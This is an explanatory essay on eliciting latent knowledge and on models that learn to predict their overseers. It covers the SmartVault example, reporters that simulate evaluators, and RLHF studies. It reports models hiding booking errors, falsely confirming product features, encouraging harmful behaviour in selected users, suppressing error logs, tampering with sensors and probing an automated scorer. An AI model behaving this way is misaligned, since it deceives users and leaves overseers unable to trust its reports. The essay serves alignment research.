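# Countermeasures against models learning to predict their overseers

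## How a model can learn to predict its evaluator

Developers train many AI systems on judgements of their outputs. These judgements come from an evaluator, or overseer, which may be a person, a team working with AI assistance, a reward model (a network that imitates human ratings) or an automated grader. Training adjusts the system so that its outputs get better judgements. The system can get them by doing the task, or by predicting what the evaluator will say and producing whatever fits the prediction. When the evaluator judges correctly, both methods give the same results, so the training data doesn't show which one the system has learned. The results differ later, when people rely on the system in a case that the evaluator would have got wrong.

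Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have written about versions of this problem since the early 2010s. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave it a concrete form. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses for its task but that does not appear in its outputs. The report's main example is an imaginary security system.

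### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and more actuators than its owner knows how to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next if the SmartVault took those actions. People look at predicted videos and mark those in which things look good. A second model learns to imitate these marks, and the system searches for an action sequence whose predicted video this model would mark as good. Nobody has to understand the action sequence, which may be far too complicated to follow.

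The search selects for a good predicted video, so a plan that lets a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens and walk off with the real one does as well as a plan that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues favoured installing many independent sensors but were unwilling to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault's own controller is already in a bad position. Their alternative is to extract the information about the screen from the predictor's network. The predictor must take the screen into account somewhere in order to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has put the screen up.

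For this they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is to use situations so simple that people are confident of the answer. For example, a weak AI might run the actuators, so that any tampering is crude enough to see. People answer questions about these situations, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The developers hope that it will go on answering truthfully where nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already had to work out what is going on, and putting the result into words may be the most natural way to answer.

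### Two ways to compute the same answer

To see what else the reporter might learn, they assume that the predictor has a particular inner structure, a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it), and multiplying these distributions gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

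P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, infers everything else (the voltage on a wire, the position of the thief, the contents of each point in the room) and reads off the second part of the video. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different variables. They see the whole video and the actions, infer the remaining variables in their net, and answer the question using the variables it concerns.

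The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each of the evaluator's variables from the state that the predictor has inferred. For example, the evaluator might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and answers with whichever of the evaluator's options covers its location.

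A different reporter uses almost none of this. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the evaluator's inference on them, and gives the answer the evaluator would reach. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, though "evaluator simulator" is more general because the evaluator need not be a person.

Let z be the state the predictor has inferred and o(z) the part of it that the evaluator can see. Let T translate the predictor's variables into the evaluator's, let H be the evaluator's inference from what it can see, and let A(q, ·) read off the answer to a question q. Then the direct translator computes A(q, T(z)) and the simulator computes A(q, H(o(z))). The training labels are the evaluator's answers, so the simulator's formula is the one that generated them. If the evaluator is right about every training question, T(z) and H(o(z)) lead to the same answers,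 and the two reporters have the same training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They give different answers in the case of the thief's screen, where the direct translator answers "No" because the diamond is in the thief's bag according to T(z), while the simulator answers "Yes" because it is on the pedestal according to H(o(z)).

Christiano and colleagues show that this contrast can be drawn without a loose sense of "knowing". Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. People see only counts of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator and the simulator are both short programs that can answer how probable it is that a certain object will be at a certain place and time. The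 direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain the object's cell pattern at that place and time. The simulator works out the counts, runs the human inference from counts to objects, and reports the result.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not carry out tidy inference in a Bayes net. But they argue that a trustworthy training strategy should not fail merely because a predictor happens to work in this simple way, and that a messier predictor probably makes an honest reporter harder to train. They also tried other simple models of prediction and found similar failures in all of them.

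### Why training may favour the simulator

When two reporters have the same loss, the one that training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The standard method, gradient descent, changes a network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. It is not obvious which of the two reporters this method would reach, but Christiano has given two reasons to fear it would be the simulator.

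Training may favour a simulator over a direct translator for two reasons. The first is that the simulator may be simpler to specify. A predictor good enough to foresee events around a vault will probably have to foresee what people do, including what they say and write, so it already contains a model of the evaluator. Training then only has to find roughly where that model predicts which answer will enter the training set. A direct translator needs rules that connect the predictor's own variables with "diamond", "camera", "theft" and every other word that a question might contain. In Christiano's illustrative count, these rules take ten times as many bits. The second reason is that a simulator reproduces the evaluator's mistakes and a direct translator does not, so mistaken labels favour the simulator when the two otherwise fit the data equally well.

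Christiano and colleagues qualified both in 2021. They moved label errors to an appendix because they saw many promising ways to reduce or tolerate them, whereas the two reporters would still tie even with perfect labels. On simplicity, they concentrated on a case that Christiano had already described, in which the reporter builds its own model of people instead of borrowing the predictor's. The evaluator's Bayes net has a fixed size, but the translation rules may grow with the size and strangeness of the predictor's. For a large enough predictor, even a simulator built from scratch could therefore be simpler than a translator. A defence that only prevents borrowing would not rule out such a simulator.

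But if the predictor happens to have a few variables that line up well with human concepts, looking up the one for the diamond is far simpler than specifying a person's entire picture of the world and reasoning through it. Which approach is simpler therefore depends largely on how far a model's concepts are from its evaluator's, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know the distance. They thought it possible that large language models mostly use human concepts, and also possible that at least some of the models' internal computation is quite alien and has no short explanation.

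### The builder and the breaker

ARC judges proposed defences with a game played on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A breaker describes a test case, for example one where the predictor and the evaluator use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that case (the direct translator), and the breaker names a bad reporter it might produce instead (the human simulator). The builder may then object that the case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

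A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is indisputably wrong, and the model has the information that makes it wrong. For example, "the diamond is in the room" is indisputably wrong if a thief has taken the diamond. A thief who replaces the diamond one carbon atom at a time over many years would make a poor counterexample, because the right answer is unclear. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means for the model to have the information. They argue that they don't need to yet, because the model clearly had it in the failures found so far.

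The breaker only has to show that a case is possible, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may break down soon after systems surpass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. They add that one can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. But losing the game is only weak evidence that a strategy would fail in practice. A strategy that loses to a contrived predictor may work on every system that anyone builds, and the group's best guess at a practical approach combines many of the ideas that the game had defeated. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

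The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later opened the game to outsiders. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) required each entry to handle every counterexample already described, so that the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. According to *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches its researchers had also considered. This is some evidence that the first report had covered the more accessible part of the problem, though people who had just read its examples would be likely to think along similar lines.

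### Six policies

When a defence defeats one bad reporter, researchers tend to describe another reporter that survives it, and the literature now contains many related examples. We have arranged them into the six policies below, where a policy is a rule that fixes what the model does in each situation. The arrangement is our own, and we test every defence against it.

The plain simulator reproduces the actual evaluator's answers, including the mistakes. It is the human simulator from the original example, and an evaluator who knows more than the simulated one can catch it. For example, a trusted person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool an onlooker, and then supply the labels in the onlooker's place. A person might be able to think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. If the operator exploits one of them and the onlooker considers only three others, the onlooker concludes that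 all is well, and a reporter that copies the onlooker gets the label wrong.

The best-inference simulator answers correctly because it reasons as well as possible from the visible evidence, in effect checking all hundred flaws and finding number 9. But it reasons only with the evaluator's concepts, so it still fails when an attack depends on something those concepts can't express. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest a fact about transistors that lets innocuous-looking operations corrupt the camera's memory.

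AI assistants might teach the evaluator about transistors, so the assisted-evaluator simulator predicts what the evaluator would conclude with all the AI help available in training. Christiano and colleagues think this simulator could survive training because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with fewer resources than any process of explanation needs to pass them on. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. On a limited budget, even the best-informed evaluator may therefore understand less than the predictor.

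Developers can also compare a reporter's answers across situations. If the same tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there reveals that its answers depend on what the evaluator can see. The check-passing simulator predicts these checks along with the evaluator's verdict and adjusts its answers to satisfy them. It is an open question whether it can always do so with a reasonable amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, but called their argument for this far from conclusive.

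A switching policy translates directly in some cases and simulates the evaluator in the rest. The crudest version would answer truthfully except in a certain year, but ordinary training probably discourages such an arbitrary rule. A more natural version arises when the reporter benefits from saving computation by answering early. Suppose a thief rigs the camera undetectably and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, the evaluator will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either "the diamond is safe" or "the evaluator will think so" answers "Yes" at that point. Christiano and colleagues saw some promise even in this case, because such a policy contains a direct translator that one might be able to extract.

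Unlike the other five policies, the approval-seeking policy has a goal, which is to win the evaluator's approval. It uses its model of the evaluator to pursue that goal, and may influence what the evaluator sees as well as predict it. A reporter that only answers questions has little opportunity to do this, but a model that also chooses the SmartVault's actions has a great deal. Christiano and colleagues largely set aside models that do such goal-directed planning themselves, and did not know whether the part of the problem they did study made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. At least one recent report suggests that models reason about their evaluators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging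 Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying to learn how their automated scorer worked more than to steal answer keys. Those agents were working on hacking tasks during an evaluation, so the finding bears only indirectly on what a question-answering reporter would learn.

We can compare the six on the hardest version of the theft, in which the thief uses an effect in the camera's transistors that no person or AI assistant has discovered. The thief leaves with the diamond while the video still shows it in place. The predictor's forecast includes all of this. The direct translator answers, "No, the thief has taken it."

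| Policy | Answer to "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" |
|---|---|
| Plain simulator | "Yes, the video shows it there." |
| Best-inference simulator | "Yes, and there is no trace of any known way to hack the camera." |
| Assisted-evaluator simulator | "Yes, and nothing that the AI assistants have discovered suggests otherwise." |
| Check-passing simulator | "Yes, and the similar run in which the picture flickered had a loose cable, which this one does not." |
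| Switching policy | "Yes," if it establishes that the evaluator will notice nothing before it establishes the theft, and otherwise "No." |
| Approval-seeking policy | "Yes, everything is in order," after it has steered the SmartVault towards the plan with the most reassuring video. |

### What it means to exclude a policy

Defences vary in how strongly they exclude a policy. The strongest make the policy impossible by removing something it needs, but it can be hard to tell whether a defence has done this. For example, a reporter without access to the predicted video may still be able to simulate someone watching it, if it can reconstruct the video from earlier stages of the predictor's computation.

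More often, the defence leaves the policy possible but gives it a higher training loss than the direct translator. Labels from the operator who exploited flaw number 9 do this to the plain simulator. A regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss that favours solutions with a chosen property such as simplicity or speed, can do the same. The policy's loss must rise relative to the direct translator's, because a tampering trick that deceives the predictor too raises the loss of both and doesn't help training distinguish them. A higher loss for the policy pushes training towards the better reporter but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

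A defence in the weakest sense only makes the policy less likely. A complexity penalty is one example if it favours the direct translator when the predictor's Bayes net is small and the simulator when it is large, and nobody knows which case applies. Another is a change to training that has produced honest reporters in experiments, with no argument that it will keep doing so in larger models. A developer may have good reason to use such a defence, but the breaker can still describe a case in which it fails.

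## Whether predicting the overseer does harm only where the overseer is wrong

A developer might accept that a model has learned to predict its evaluator and still see little reason to worry. The direct translator and the plain simulator disagree about the diamond only because the thief's screen has fooled the person watching. If evaluators rarely make such mistakes, the developer could put up with the simulator and spend the effort on better cameras and better-informed people. The argument runs as follows:

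1. Where the evaluator is right, the simulator and the translator give the same answer.
2. An answer does harm through its content, whatever computation produced it.
3. The simulator therefore does more harm than the translator only inside the error region, the set of situations in which the evaluator's judgement is wrong.
4. Shrinking the error region therefore reduces the harm, and a small enough region makes the simulator acceptable.

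The first premise is nearly true by definition, as long as the simulator has inferred the facts correctly. The second is plausible for a single answer that somebody reads and acts on. The rest of the argument follows for a fixed stream of questions. If a share p of the questions falls in the error region and a wrong answer does at most c in harm, the simulator's average extra harm is at most p × c, and halving p halves that limit.

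But the questions an evaluator gets wrong include every question on which it has no knowledge for the model to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a questioner who trains a model on superstitions about broken mirrors, is satisfied that it now tells the truth, and asks it for a superintelligent insight. The model predicts what the questioner is most likely to believe and blames all problems on the questioner's outgroup, which delights the questioner. An evaluator can be right about every test question and still know nothing useful about the questions on which people most want a superhuman model's help.

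### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

The fourth step treats p as a share of all situations, but a planner doesn't pick situations at random. Suppose the SmartVault's planner considers 1,000 plans and predicts the score out of 10 that the evaluator would give each one. The evaluator would judge 990 of them correctly and give none of these more than 7. The other 10 are bad plans, such as putting a screen in front of the camera, which the evaluator would mistakenly score at 9. The planner takes the plan with the highest predicted score, so it always takes one of these 10. The evaluator is therefore wrong about every plan the planner carries out, even though it is wrong about only 1% of the plans considered.

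Reducing the evaluator's mistakes helps little here. If better training eliminated nine of the ten, the planner would choose the one bad plan that the evaluator still misjudged. Weakening the search helps more. A planner that looks at only 10 of the 1,000 plans, drawn at random, has about a 10% chance of including a bad one. With 100 plans the chance is about 65%, and with 500 it is about 99.9%. The same evaluator therefore becomes less safe to rely on as the planner gets better at searching.

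The example depends on the bad plans scoring higher than every plan the evaluator judges correctly. If the evaluator scored them at 6 and a good plan at 7, the planner would never choose them and the mistakes would do no damage. But there is some reason to expect the bad plans to score higher. A plan that really stops a thief has to work within the limits of the building, and may leave a broken door or a few seconds of alarming video, whereas a plan that controls the video can show the evaluator whatever would score best.

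A reporter that simulates the evaluator can't prevent this. It approves the 10 bad plans just as the evaluator would, and, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the SmartVault is again under pressure to tamper with its sensors. A system without a separate planner can have the same problem, because reinforcement learning tries many outputs and makes the highly rated ones more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data tilts the learned reward and that tilt shifts the trained model towards uncritical agreement with its users.

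### Making the evaluator wrong more often

In the example of the 1,000 plans, the mistakes exist before the planner starts searching. A model can also create new ones if its actions affect what the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common method, people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and training pushes the system towards outputs with a high predicted reward.

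Their evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. For a sequence of events s, let G(s) be its true value and G_obs(s) the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the observations. Let J and J_obs be the averages of these two quantities over everything a policy does. If the same events always produce the same observations, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs, whatever its J. The evaluator's error can go in either direction:

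E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation E⁻ and a lower J, so it gives up real value to make a better impression.

Both appear when an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as one it never attempted. If the evaluator seldom suspects suppression, a log with no error looks better than one with an error, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. In a second version, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator finds tiresome. An overly suspicious evaluator takes the missing message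 to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to produce the detailed log.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show at least one of these two failures when compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs. By definition, the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻ equals J_obs − J. Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference must grow, which requires average overestimation to rise or average underestimation to fall.

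Overjustification is a problem for the third premise. In one of the paper's simulations with the detailed log, the evaluator's estimate of the assistant's behaviour was exactly right, yet the behaviour was still worse than the quiet installation. The evaluator would have been wrong only about the option the assistant avoided, so a developer who checked its verdicts on everything the assistant did would find no mistakes.

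Lang and colleagues also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. In three of four test settings, it found the best policy where standard RLHF had not, though they attributed one of those three successes to luck. The method requires the developer to know how the evaluator forms beliefs, which is hard to specify for a real person.

### Experiments with people and simulated users

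In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes people worse at judging a model. They used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how people checked code in a pilot study. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

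After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. For problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues also counted how often people accepted the wrong output.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
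| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

At face value, the region where the overseer is wrong grew by more than half on each task, although the problems stayed the same. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so people relied on their own tests, and some of the wrong programs passed all of them.

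Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The outputs may still have fooled the people in the study, but the figures are a poor guide to what properly implemented RLHF does. The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had earlier helped produce some of the evidence for it.

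That evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one environment, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like environment, some users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them in harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

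Improving the feedback sometimes moved the problem to other cases the overseer still got wrong. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped inventing bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips.

It is less clear what kind of policy the chatbots had learned. When asked to write out their reasoning, they nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, which one would not expect from a policy that openly aims at approval. But the written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind the advice, so it doesn't show which kind they learned. Another weakness is that the simulated users' ratings were not meant to represent those of most real people.

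Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked whether a model trained in this way loses track of the truth or merely stops reporting it. They gave a shopping assistant, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, private information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. Training for immediate customer satisfaction raised the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature from 11.8% to 67.9% when the information showed that it didn't, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing.

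Liang and colleagues also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of its answer to measure its belief. By this measure, the model had not become much more confused about the product, but its claims depended far less on its beliefs than before. An evaluator simulator would produce the same pattern. However, a multiple-choice answer is also an output of the model, so it is an imperfect measure of what the model knows.

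To shrink the error region, a developer must also be able to measure it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly reversed the preferences people had just expressed between two texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the reversals. So for some comparisons, people may have no stable judgement for a model to predict. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the usual accuracy score barely changed. A developer who watched only that score could miss a large increase in mistakes.

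### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose that nobody searches over plans, that the model's outputs don't affect the evaluator's beliefs, and that the evaluator is right about every training question. The translator's answer still depends on the diamond, while the simulator's answer depends on the evaluator. Replacing the evaluator may therefore change the simulator's answers even if the facts stay the same.

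For example, a developer might have an engineer ask and answer all the training questions for the SmartVault, then sell it to jewellers who, unlike the engineer, can't recognise a looped video. One simulator that fits the training data predicts what the engineer would say. Another predicts what the person asking would say, which in training was always the engineer. When a jeweller asks about a looped video, the first is still as accurate as the engineer, but the second answers that the diamond is safe, even though the engineer would have spotted the loop. Williams and colleagues observed something similar when their trained chatbot gave different advice to two simulated users who were identical except for a description of their character.

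An evaluator may also be absent. An approval-seeking policy can give accurate answers as long as somebody checks them, because accuracy wins approval. If it can detect that nobody will check a particular log, it no longer has that reason to make the log accurate.

A defender of the original claim could reply that the jeweller's mistakes also count, and that the error region should cover every evaluator the model might predict. This saves the third premise, but then the developer can't measure the region just by testing the engineer.

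Even a correct answer can be less useful when it comes from a simulator. Suppose a jeweller who is 90% sure the diamond is in place asks the reporter. A "Yes" from a translator that is right 99% of the time should raise this to about 99.9%. A "Yes" from a simulator of the jeweller should leave it at 90%, since it only repeats the jeweller's conclusion. A jeweller who mistakes the simulator for a translator might send the night guard home. The simulator would be wrong no more often than the jeweller, but each mistake would do more harm, because the guard who might have caught it would be gone.

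### Predicting people as part of the job

Models often have to predict people's judgements to be useful. An assistant asked to find a quiet hotel near the station has to work out what the user would count as quiet and near. Even the direct translator needs a model of the evaluator's concepts to put its knowledge into the evaluator's terms.

Christiano has also proposed agents designed to predict approval. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The proposal's appeal is that such an agent will not conceal its errors or resist correction if it predicts that the overseer would disapprove, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may have reason to do both. *Abstract approval-direction* considers an agent that could take its user's brain apart to learn everything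 in it. The agent needs very little insight into people to predict that the user would object. According to Christiano, a lazy overseer would get a half-hearted agent, which is much easier to notice and fix than an agent working against its overseer.

The agent is also supposed to rank actions by the overseer's rating without trying to change how the overseer rates. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because an action can influence the rating it later receives. Limiting reward to single steps can reduce the incentive to influence ratings, but the agent may still find an action that the overseer misjudges. If 10 of 1,000 actions look better than they are, the agent will choose one of them. Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer alongside the agent, so that the overseer always understands enough to catch the agent's mistakes. However, the agent's decisions can then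 be no better than the overseer's judgement. In chess, for example, the agent would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good.

Whether predicting the overseer does harm depends largely on whether the model predicts what the overseer wants or what they will approve. The traveller in the booking experiment wants a seat on a plane, and will approve of a message confirming one. When the booking fails, an assistant guided by what the traveller wants could try another flight or report the error. An assistant guided by approval only has to send a message the traveller will approve of, and it can do that by hiding the error, which leaves the traveller without a seat. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, the first assistant is trying to raise J and the second is trying to raise J_obs.

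The distinction is harder to draw when the assistant can change what someone wants. In another environment from Williams and colleagues, users were undecided about a harmful step such as taking up smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. They then wanted what the chatbot had steered them towards, so serving their new wishes would not undo the harm.

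### When the claim holds

Predicting the overseer does harm only in cases the overseer gets wrong, and in proportion to how common those cases are, if three conditions hold. The cases that reach the model must not depend on where the overseer goes wrong. The model's outputs must not affect what the overseer sees or believes. And the model must keep predicting the same overseer whose accuracy the developer measured. A program that sorts invoices as a particular accountant would could meet all three conditions. If the accountant misfiles 1% of the invoices, so does the program, and it would make fewer errors if it predicted a more careful accountant.

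Some of the conditions can be relaxed. A planner can still search over plans if the best plan that the evaluator judges correctly always scores higher than any bad plan it overrates. A limited view does no harm if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is acting and reasons perfectly about its effects. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs then equals J, because such an evaluator could work out the policy's value without observing anything, but they consider this case unrealistic. How much harm a mistake does also matters. An error rate of 1% may be fine for invoices but far too high for irreversible decisions.

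The SmartVault is far from meeting these conditions. Its planner searches for high scores, its actions can affect the camera, and its owner may know less than the people who trained it. Its developers would need a reporter that translates directly even inside the error region. They could try to get one by training only on questions outside that region, though impossibility theorems limit what such training can guarantee.

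## Training only on questions the evaluator answers correctly

If the simulator and the direct translator disagree only where the evaluator is wrong, a developer can try to keep those questions out of training. People label only the questions they can answer reliably, the model trains on these alone, and the developer hopes that it will also answer other questions truthfully. This strategy failed in the first round of the builder-breaker game because the simulator fits perfect labels as well as the translator does. It may still help in practice, because it leaves out mislabelled questions, which favour the simulator.

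### Selecting the questions

The simplest filter is to have evaluators skip any question they aren't sure about. This removes many hard questions but keeps the worst mistakes, because someone watching a looped video of the diamond may be sure that it is there. Letting only a weak AI run the actuators works better, because an AI that can't loop a video can't fool even a gullible onlooker that way. But every training situation is then simpler than the ones in which people will later rely on the reporter.

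Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to catch confident mistakes. Before a person records that the diamond is safe, the critic might point out that a shadow in the video hasn't moved for an hour, and the person could then skip the question. Skipping most questions does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues expect criticism to be fairly easy for a model that can predict events, people's judgements and the truth, since it must already understand human reasoning well.

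Taking this much care over every label may take too much work, so another suggestion is to look for the few labels that matter most. This requires some situations, held out of training, in which a simulator and a translator would disagree. The developer can use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's answers, to find the examples that pushed the reporter towards the evaluator's answers in those situations, and then relabel or delete them. However, people can only construct such situations for kinds of tampering that somebody already understands.

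### Judging only clear-cut comparisons

Even a correct label contains arbitrary choices. One person writes "Yes, it's on the pedestal" and another writes "Yes, nobody has moved it." A reporter trained to reproduce labels exactly does better if it predicts who wrote the label and how that person writes, which favours the simulator even when every label is correct.

Christiano and colleagues would therefore replace imitation with comparison. To score an answer A, the developer generates an alternative answer A′ and asks a person to compare them:

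loss(A) = 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise

Both wordings now have a loss of 0, while "No, it's in Paris" has a loss of 1 compared with either. An honest answer is penalised only when a person confidently prefers a worse one, which should happen much less often than a difference in wording. But the rule is just as lenient towards a simulator, and an evasive answer can also avoid a penalty if nobody is sure that the alternative is better.

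Forecasts are harder to compare. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stayed, a forecast of 90% looks better, but the 10% may have been reasonable because unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues would avoid this problem by asking about one sampled course of events at a time, in which the diamond either stays or goes. Repeating the question over many samples then estimates the probability.

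### What a mislabel costs

An illustrative calculation shows how accurate the labels need to be. Suppose training chooses the policy that minimizes the length of its shortest description plus its loss on the labels, both measured in bits. A policy that gives the recorded label a probability of p loses −log₂ p bits on that label. Gradient descent doesn't literally minimize this sum, but the sum captures how a preference for some policies can trade off against fit to the data.

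Let the direct translator start with an advantage of 9,000 bits. On a mislabel that the simulator can predict, the simulator gives the recorded answer a probability close to 1. If the translator gives it 1/32, the mislabel costs the translator 5 bits more than the simulator. After 1,800 such mislabels the two policies are level, and the next one puts the simulator ahead. If 1% of the labels are predictable mistakes, this takes 180,000 examples. For an advantage of B bits, a cost of c bits per mislabel and an error rate of ε, the number of examples is

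N = B / (c × ε)

With an error rate of 0.1%, the translator's advantage lasts for 1.8 million examples, and with one error in a billion it lasts for 1.8 trillion. Collecting more data at the same error rate therefore reduces the translator's advantage. This applies only to predictable mistakes. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong key at random, neither policy can predict it, and both lose about the same number of bits.

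Christiano and colleagues use a simpler rule of thumb. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, because the dataset will probably contain no errors. For a billion examples, they would want an error rate of about one in a billion, which they think people could achieve with realistic care. Learning from fewer examples would relax the requirement, but some ways of doing so are risky. A reporter that learns quickly by sharing the predictor's parameters, for instance, may also use the predictor's model of people. A reporter that has to translate from a very unfamiliar predictor may need a lot of data in any case.

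The calculation assumed that the translator started ahead. If the simulator starts ahead instead, perfect labels leave it ahead. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted first to find a training method biased towards honesty. By their account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same problem earlier, put more weight on the data. He argued that the best possible predictor of the labels will always use a model of the person who produced them.

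### Two theorems about perfect and imperfect feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned these arguments into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by causal arrows in which some variables are the model's decisions and one is its reward. They define an honest model as one that answers a question with the value it believes most likely, and a robustly capable model as one that gives the answer with the highest expected reward in every situation it is meant to handle.

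Let Y be the true answer to a question, E the evaluator's best guess, and x what the model can see. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some x in training, the most likely value of E given x differs from the most likely value of Y given x.

For example, suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and the model can recognise a certain kind of bug. If the engineer misses 60% of these bugs, the model best predicts the labels by answering "correct" when it sees one, so it can learn to repeat the engineer's mistake. If the engineer misses 40%, the best prediction is "faulty", which is also the truth. A model that gives a single answer then gains nothing by answering dishonestly, even though the engineer is often wrong. A model trained to give probabilities would still score better by giving "correct"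 a 40% probability, to match how often the engineer misses the bug.

The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Reward depends on matching E, so where the most likely value of E differs from the most likely value of Y, the false answer earns the most expected reward. A model that answers honestly there loses reward and doesn't count as robustly capable. A single kind of learnable mistake is enough for this result, whereas the translator was still favored despite 1,799 mislabels in the calculation above. The results differ because the calculation allowed a preference for the translator to outweigh some loss, while the theorem considers only models that earn as much reward as they could.

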